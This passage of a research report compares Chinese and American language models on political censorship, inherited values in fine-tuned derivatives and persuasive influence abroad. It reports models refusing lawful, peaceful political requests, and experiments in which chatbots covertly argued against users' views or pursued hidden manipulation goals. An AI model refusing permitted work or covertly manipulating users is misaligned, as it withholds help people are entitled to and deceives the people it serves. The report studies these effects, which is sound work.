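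Averaging helps with some of these problems. Tao and colleagues used ten versions of the instructions for most of their models and found no systematic effect of wording, though all ten were in English. Repeating a question 20 times, as Haslett and colleagues did, evens out random variation but can't correct for a misleading format. Refusals are another problem. Five of the 20 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, would not rate some of the 19 actions, so the researchers had to leave those models out of the main comparison for that survey.

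Tao and colleagues warn against using survey answers to predict what a model does in ordinary conversation. The model-written descriptions that Buyl and colleagues studied are closer to normal use, but each model judged its own text, and a model biased against activists may also misjudge how negative its descriptions of them are.

Open descriptions of politicians revealed clear national differences, while the moral surveys revealed hardly any. The format could explain this, but so could the subject, since Chinese rules probably matter most when models describe politicians. The best way to find out would be to compare many Chinese, American and European models on long, realistic requests for family or moral advice, which nobody seems to have done.

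### What models refuse to say about China

The evidence on Chinese politics is much stronger, because several teams using different methods have found the same thing. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about protests, dissidents and other political subjects in China, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

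Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers left out or contradicted all the key facts, compared with 6–10% for the American models.

These results are hard to explain by a lack of technical skill, because the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules having increased refusals, though one early model is weak evidence.

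Most of those models date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked the models in English for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as writing a statement or organising a petition. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

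| Where the activity takes place | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave a detailed plan when the petition was in a Canadian city, but declined and pointed the user to official channels when it was in China.

The second row of the table matters most to people in Africa, South Asia and Latin America. A Ghanaian who wants help with a petition in Accra is much more likely to get it from an American model. The foreign cities tested included Washington and Atlanta, so the rate for African cities might differ.

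The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests that involved organising others, compared with 32.6% of those that only expressed an opinion. Even when the organisers supported the government, the models refused 53.7% of the time. This resembles censorship on Chinese social media, where earlier research found that officials often tolerate criticism but suppress posts that could lead to collective action. The models were less selective than the censors, and also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone.

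The evidence that Chinese models avoid politics in general is weaker. Liu and colleagues also compared refusals of harmful political and non-political requests. Chinese models showed extra caution about politics, but this could easily have been chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left GPT-4o and Gemini out of the American group.

Two other tests support the narrower finding about China. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) paired questions about China with similar ones about the West. One pair covered the Tiananmen killings and the shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio. In 29 of 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but answered the one about the West. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 questions.

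*InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how willing 19 models were to help with ordinary political claims and with claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash helped with 96% of the ordinary claims and 18% of those critical of China. Ten of the models dropped by less than 10 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5 helped with more of the claims critical of China (83%) than the ordinary ones (70%). Kimi K3 dropped by 64 points, but Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China before the model could answer. Someone running Kimi K3 on their own machine would not encounter that filter, so the 64-point drop partly reflects Moonshot's service rather than the model.

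### What the US government found

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested Chinese models for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points. The department also promotes American AI exports, so it has an interest in the result. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI warned that censorship and security weaknesses might pose risks to developers, consumers and national security.

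CAISI's December 2025 figures for Kimi K2 Thinking are less alarming than that warning. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the talking points, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. In English it agreed with 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic with very few. A Colombian or Egyptian who used Kimi in their own language would therefore seldom have encountered these talking points. The result is fairly convincing because CAISI, a US government body, had strong reason to find propaganda and reported so little in those languages.

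Newer models have had less scrutiny of this kind. In August 2026, shortly after Kimi K3 came out, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI no longer published results on content manipulation by Chinese models (Khanna 2026). CAISI had tested Kimi K3 with its British counterpart but reported mainly on the model's hacking ability. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that officials held back the results for months. African governments that want current information about Chinese models' political answers can't rely on the US government to provide it.

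### How the language of the question changes the answer

American models also become more favourable to Beijing when people use Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in English and Chinese. Research assistants who didn't know which language each answer came from judged the Chinese one more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance.

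OpenAI doesn't have to obey Chinese censors, so the training text is the most likely cause. Waight and colleagues searched a large public collection of web text and found that 1.64% of its Chinese documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was nearly 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would not remove most of them.

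To test whether state-scripted articles change a model, the researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on them. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

The same thing seems to happen elsewhere. In a comparison of 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly within their borders, American models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English when the country's press was less free. The researchers have since found the same pattern in newer models. This part of the study shows only a correlation and leaves out languages that many countries share, such as Spanish and French. But it suggests that a government that tightly controls its newspapers may influence what an American chatbot says about it, without asking the company for anything.

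Studies differ on whether Chinese models refuse more often in Chinese or in English. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, though the difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Liu and colleagues found that the models openly refused requests about China less often in Chinese. Instead, they sidestepped more often, in 23% of political answers in Chinese compared with 2% in English. A test that counted only refusals would therefore make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are.

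Colville and colleagues found that Qwen3's English answers aggressively defended Beijing's policy in Xinjiang, but its Thai and Hindi answers cited Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. On China's international reputation, an older Qwen model's answers listed criticisms in English and Malay but not in Thai or Hindi. They asked each question only three times, so the results don't reliably show how often such differences occur. Still, an Indian company that tested Qwen only in English could easily misjudge what its Hindi-speaking customers would see.

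### NurAI and Xinjiang

NurAI, Malaysia's Islamic chatbot, shows how a foreign model's politics can appear in a product that promises local values. Its developer, Zetrix, which also runs online government services, adapted DeepSeek's V3 model with help from DeepSeek's engineers to give advice based on Islamic law in Malay, Indonesian, Arabic and English. Zetrix advertised it as an alternative to AI "built on secular Western-centric data", according to The Wire China, and said that Islamic scholars from Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt had contributed.

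The treatment of Uyghurs, who are mostly Muslim, is a sensitive subject for these users. Malaysians have protested outside the Chinese embassy in support of the Uyghurs. When Colville and colleagues asked NurAI about human rights in Xinjiang, it repeated Beijing's account. It also declined to recommend any Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, on the grounds that contact with certain groups "may have security implications".

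Some answers combined Chinese positions with religious language. When asked in Malay about supporting Taiwan's democracy, NurAI cited an Islamic perspective that recognises the One-China principle. Asked whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, it advised against judging people hastily without enough knowledge. A Malaysian user might well take these answers for the views of the Islamic scholars.

The adaptation did change some answers. In English, NurAI gave a balanced account of Taiwan's history, but a stray apostrophe in the same question brought back the claim that Taiwan has always belonged to China. The local training seems to have hidden DeepSeek's earlier answers without replacing them. When asked who owned land that China, Malaysia and Indonesia all claim, NurAI gave different answers depending on the language of the question.

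A Swedish state agency that counters foreign influence paid for the report by Colville and colleagues, who were looking for propaganda and didn't measure how often ordinary users get such answers. Colville also reported in The Wire China that NurAI justified Beijing's policies towards the Uyghurs, but this is not independent confirmation because it comes from the same researcher.

### Does retraining remove inherited values?

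Fine-tuning mainly changes a model's behavior on the topics its new examples cover. If a team trains Qwen on farming advice and Ugandan radio shows, few of the examples will mention Taiwan, so the training is unlikely to change its answers about Taiwan much. The model could learn excellent Luganda and still give the political answers Alibaba trained it to give.

Several models that developers outside China adapted from Chinese ones repeat Beijing's positions in at least some answers. Abeja, a Japanese company with government funding, built a model on Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about abuses in Xinjiang, it gave the allegations alongside Beijing's denials. One answer described the model as developed by Alibaba Cloud and "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". Most of the models they tested from Bespoke Labs, a Californian start-up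 that used Qwen and DeepSeek, also kept to Chinese positions. A Singaporean government-backed model based on Qwen3 did so in some languages but not others.

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese originals and some adaptations, and found none completely free of official Chinese influence. This is the widest comparison of adapted models so far, but the sample is far from representative of the more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face.

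Retraining can work when it covers the subject directly. Waight and colleagues needed only a few thousand articles to make Llama more favourable to Beijing, and there is no obvious reason the same method could not work in the other direction. It is harder to know which subjects to cover. A small team in Kampala may think to include Tiananmen but not the Belt and Road Initiative or religious policy in Tibet.

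A newer test found that none of DeepSeek's censorship carried over to a model trained on its answers. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that CTGT, a San Francisco company, used answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash to train another model, mainly to improve its financial reasoning. CTGT then compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about China. DeepSeek's answer denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer said that the evidence showed they existed.

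CTGT's test involved distillation, whereas NurAI and Sunflower started from Chinese weights and so could inherit much more. CTGT also tested only one pair of models, and it sells customised AI to companies worried about this problem. An earlier study, cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), found that R1's censorship did pass to models distilled from it. The results could differ because the training answers covered different subjects, but neither study settles the question.

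Developers who adapt open-weight models can also add their own restrictions, so a government can either remove Beijing's censorship or replace it with its own. In early 2025, models that Indian companies had built on DeepSeek refused to discuss Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record, according to Colville and colleagues. A university in the United Arab Emirates adapted Qwen2.5 into a model that gave the facts about abuses in UAE-run prisons in Yemen when answering in English, but called the same information unreliable in Arabic.

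### Are American models foreign too?

An American model also brings a foreign outlook to a user in Ghana. The best evidence is that GPT-4o is far from Ghana on Tao and colleagues' map. They suggest that people who write with GPT may unintentionally express more trust in others or more support for gender equality than they would in their own words. A chatbot might also encourage a young Ghanaian to put personal ambition ahead of family duties without presenting this as one view among several.

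American models avoid some political subjects too. In Liu and colleagues' test, they refused 22.9% of requests about political activity in China and none of the identical requests about a foreign democracy. The refusals may be meant to protect users from arrest, or the models may have learned caution from Chinese text. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-generated summary of other research, also reports that major American models often refuse to criticise Xi Jinping but readily criticise democratic leaders. Still, Chinese models refused nearly four times as often as American ones in Liu and colleagues' test.

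The two influences also have different causes. Chinese law requires companies to keep certain political statements out of their services. No American law requires GPT-4o's values to resemble Finland's, and the resemblance probably comes from a mixture of English text, raters' preferences and company rules. Those values are still foreign to someone in Amman, but a user can get much closer to a Jordanian perspective by asking GPT-4o for one, whereas DeepSeek may refuse to give a critical account of Xinjiang.

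A model that fits local values better is not better for everyone in the country. When someone identifying as gay asked NurAI how to protect their rights, it called such conduct impermissible in Islam and recommended gradual repentance. The average Malaysian may agree with that more than with ChatGPT's likely answer, but the person asking may not. Surveys that compare a model with a national average miss this problem, because even a model that matched the average perfectly would give many people advice they reject.

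Buyl and colleagues doubt that a neutral model is possible. They draw on the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who argued that democracies should let competing views confront each other openly instead of searching for a neutral one. Applied to AI, her argument supports having several models with different, known leanings. A newspaper in Nairobi could easily do this by asking both Claude and Qwen about a Chinese-built railway, though the two might well agree on questions about marriage or divorce.

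## Do default models change how people think and write?

AI writing suggestions can make people's English more American in style, and a chatbot instructed to persuade can shift political opinions, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that ordinary use of a foreign chatbot changes what people believe. Most of the large experiments took place in rich countries. India is the main exception, and comparable studies in Africa and Latin America are hard to find.

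A country's models can change opinions abroad only if people there use one and ask about a subject on which models differ. They must then find the answer convincing and still hold the new view later. Fewer people meet each further condition, so even a very popular model could change few minds.

### How many people does a default reach?

Microsoft puts AI use in the Global South at 15.4% of working-age people in early 2026. Suppose that 15% of those users choose DeepSeek, slightly more than its share in several of its stronger African markets:

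share of working-age people using DeepSeek = 15.4% × 15% ≈ 2.3%

A country with ten million working-age people would then have 1.54 million AI users, of whom 231,000 use DeepSeek.

Such numbers are hard to reconcile with claims that default models shape how billions of people think. About 5.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64. Microsoft's averages for the North, the South and the world imply that about 80% of them, or 4.2 billion, live in its Global South, which must include China to be that large. Excluding China's roughly one billion leaves about 3.2 billion. If 15.4% of them use AI, that is nearly 500 million people across all suppliers, and about 74 million for DeepSeek. About half of the world's people cannot use AI yet because they lack the necessary electricity, internet connection or computing, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*.

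People also read model-written text without opening a chatbot. Suppose a mobile operator in the country of ten million builds its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen, and three million people use it. If DeepSeek users are as likely as anyone else to be among them, the two Chinese models together reach about 3.16 million people, nearly 14 times as many as DeepSeek alone. But most of the operator's customers will ask about data bundles, and there is no reason to expect Qwen's answers to differ from GPT's on that subject. Indirect use matters more when the product gives health advice or summarises the news.

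### What do people ask?

Most questions people ask ChatGPT are practical. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that programming accounts for 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, and games and role-play for 0.4%. Requests for everyday guidance and information are far more common.

Politics also makes up a small share of conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, even though the midterm elections were weeks away. Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for Africa, South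 Asia or Latin America.

A heavy user who sends ChatGPT 1,000 typical messages a year would send about 19 on relationships or personal matters, which is enough for its advice to matter. But American and Chinese models answer most everyday moral questions alike, so changing the default from one to the other would probably make little difference.

The models differ most on Chinese politics, and the language of the question affects how much of this users see. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with an OpenAI model and found Chinese state propaganda and anti-American bias most often in answers to questions in Simplified Chinese and least often in English. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) found a similar pattern in moral judgments, with DeepSeek diverging most from four American models when it rated scenarios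 about institutions in Mandarin, including some related to corruption. A Kenyan who writes in English is therefore less likely to see these differences than someone who writes in Chinese.

### How AI suggestions changed Indian writing

Writing tools can influence people on any subject, because their suggestions appear in every email. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024). Each person wrote four short pieces in English: three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. While they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept or ignore.

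The researchers used software that turns each text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists:

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

Here A and B are the lists for two texts, and A · B is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Texts with more similar wording and content score closer to 1. The researchers also trained a simple program to guess whether an Indian or an American wrote each piece.

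| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Program guesses the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Program guesses the writer's country, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Average time per task, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per task, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

The rise in similarity was 0.44 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). To see whose writing had changed, the researchers compared the texts each group wrote with AI to those the other group wrote without it. AI brought the Indians' texts closer to the Americans' unassisted writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' texts closer to the Indians' unassisted writing by 0.12.

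The emails are the most interesting result because they contain no festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's country, so AI must have changed the style as well as the subject. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain this, since the Indians' grammatical errors fell no more than the Americans'. In the other tasks, the content also became more generic. One Indian writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while another using AI wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

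GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first for a favourite food, and Christmas first for a festival. Three of the Indians who used AI wrote about sushi, compared with none of those who didn't. Without AI, 13 of 24 Indians (54%) chose an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of 36 (44%) with AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The share who wrote about Christmas was nearly the same in both groups.

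The experiment is good evidence of an effect while people use the tool, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of texts that came from only 118 people, so their statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results. AI wrote 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', so the Indians' writing may have shifted more partly because they accepted more suggestions. The researchers regard that greater reliance as part of the problem, which is reasonable if Indians generally use such tools more.

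The experiment did not test whether the Indian participants kept writing this way once the suggestions stopped, or whether they thought differently about Diwali. It also did not include a Chinese model. Qwen might push Indian writing in much the same direction, since Chinese developers also train on a lot of English text.

### Can a chatbot change political opinions?

A chatbot used to persuade people can have a large effect. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in earlier American elections. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

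*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing British people's views on policy. The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they did no better than the debaters. Participants were bad at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour as well.

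These chatbots were instructed to persuade, which ordinary ones usually aren't. Velez and colleagues came closer to everyday use by building a chatbot on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 that 3,160 Americans used for their own purposes. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the point moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a ballot on the question, the hidden campaign would have changed the result by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

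The chatbot rarely had an opening for its hidden campaign. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But the shortage of persuasive messages explains only part of the result. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings got more than twice as many of these messages as those with the fewest, yet their views didn't change any more.

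The largest relevant experiment in India comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people, including 2,762 in India. The model had a hidden goal, such as getting someone to support a policy, put more money into a risky fund or prefer one food supplement. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. The model generally changed more minds than the cards on policy and investment. Results on health were mixed, and the model had no clear effect on whether people would pay for a trial of the supplement.

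Indians' responses differed from those of Americans or Britons in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons measured how often people changed their minds or acted, rather than how much the chatbot added beyond the cards, so they don't show whether Indians are easier or harder to persuade. But the differences make it risky to apply American results to India, let alone to Ethiopia or Bolivia.

### How long do the effects last?

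Most of the change fades, though some can last for months. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale after five to ten months, about 15% of its original size. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), another British study, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

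Helpful effects can fade even faster. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, gave about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore different kinds of help with real photographs that had false captions. A fact-checking chatbot made people slightly better at telling true claims from false ones. A week later this advantage was gone, and Indian participants who had used the chatbot had declined relative to those who got no help, even on claims it had never discussed.

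| Experiment | Where | Effect at the time | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion on policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Britain | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Open persuasion on basic income (Velez and colleagues) | United States | 0.36 standard deviations | Not reported |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion (Velez and colleagues) | United States | 0.034 standard deviations | Not reported |
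| Assigned chat with a chatbot favouring social media (Velez and colleagues) | United States | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after three weeks |
| Fact-checking chatbot (Jaidka and colleagues) | United States, India, Singapore | 0.097 standard deviations | None after one week |

These results allow a rough estimate for the country of ten million. Suppose a tenth of its 231,000 DeepSeek users, or 23,100 people, ask about a disputed Chinese subject in a given year. If each answer were as persuasive as the open conversation about basic income, about 4,850 of them would change sides. If a seventh of those still held the new view months later, that would be about 690 people, or 0.007% of the working-age population.

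This is a guess based on American and British results, and it counts only one conversation per person. Repeated answers could have a larger effect, and so could a health service or news app that uses a Chinese model. The effect could also be smaller, because DeepSeek's answers are usually less forceful than those of a chatbot instructed to persuade.

### Advice, omissions and official answers

A model can affect people's lives without changing their opinions, by giving advice that doesn't fit where they live. A tenant in Nairobi who asks about an eviction might get an answer based on American law. A woman in rural Peru might learn about a medical test that her clinic doesn't offer. A Ghanaian widow asking about her husband's land may need advice that accounts for customary law and relatives' claims, but a model trained mostly on English text may treat inheritance as a matter between spouses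 and a court. American and Chinese models could easily make the same mistakes, so replacing one with the other may not help. Using local documents and reviewers would probably help more.

Missing facts are harder to notice than bad advice. *Echoes of Power* (2025) reports that DeepSeek refused to answer 12 questions, including whether China is a democracy, and suggested changing the subject. A user who sees a refusal can ask another chatbot. But if an answer about a Chinese-built railway describes the jobs it created and leaves out the debt, only someone who already knows about the debt will notice.

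Chatbots may also make people overconfident. Jaidka and colleagues cite an experiment in which 894 people in the United States and India got the same political information either from a chatbot or as a list. The chatbot users felt more confident and thought they had learned more, but were worse at spotting misinformation.

A ministry's chatbot also carries official authority. Nigerians who ask GovGuide about a government service will reasonably take the answer as the government's position. Egyptians may do the same with Karnak Chat, despite its Chinese base model. If the chatbot gets an eligibility rule wrong, people may miss out on a benefit and never check, because the ministry seems to be the best source. Nobody seems to have measured how much a government logo increases trust in a chatbot's answers. A ministry can reduce the risk by making the chatbot quote the relevant law or official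 page and by giving people a way to reach an official.

### The sceptical case

The results so far give strong reason to doubt that default models change political opinions much. Few people ask chatbots about politics, most effects fade, and people also hear from relatives, radio stations, churches and mosques. Hidden persuasion also has a commercial cost. In the basic-income experiment, people who used the persuasive version were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

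Distrust also weakens a chatbot's influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, found that a chatbot was less able to correct misconceptions when people had read that it favoured the party they opposed. The effect was strong on four topics and close to zero on two. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. A Ugandan who knows that DeepSeek is Chinese may therefore discount what it says about Taiwan, but loses that protection if a local app offers the same model under another name.

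One objection to the sceptics is that Americans have plenty of other information about American policy, while many Africans know little about Xinjiang and may believe the first answer they get. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and hidden persuasion still did little. But a user who asks DeepSeek directly about Xinjiang gets a full answer, which is closer to the open conversation than to a passing mention. The sceptics are probably right that this affects few people, but they may underestimate how strongly it affects them.

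An eight-week experiment also provides little evidence about how people are affected by using one chatbot from secondary school onwards. The World Bank, summarising research by Chatterji and colleagues, reports that adults under 26 sent about half of all adults' ChatGPT messages, and that use has grown faster in low- and middle-income countries.

The sceptical case is much weaker for writing. People often ask for help with emails and essays, and a model's suggestions can change the text without persuading the writer of anything.

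### What evidence would decide it?

The most useful study would randomly assign people in countries such as Kenya, India and Brazil to a year of free access to either an American or a Chinese chatbot. Researchers could measure opinions about both countries, family values and knowledge of local law before and after. They could also ask people to write without AI at the end, which would show whether any style they picked up from the chatbot lasts. A third group with no new chatbot would help separate the effect of AI in general from the effect of its country of origin.

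Small effects need very large studies. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a common rule of thumb is:

people needed per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 would require about 1,600 people in each group, and detecting one as small as 0.034 would require nearly 14,000. Measuring everyone's views beforehand can reduce these numbers considerably, as it did for Velez and colleagues.

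If people given American chatbots and people given Chinese ones still held similar opinions after a year, the country behind the default model would matter mainly for cost, access and security of supply. If the two groups showed a lasting difference only on Chinese politics, that would support worries about censorship. If both groups' views on family or personal values shifted in the same direction, and the views of a group given no new chatbot did not, the influence would come from what American and Chinese models have in common, and switching between them wouldn't remove it.
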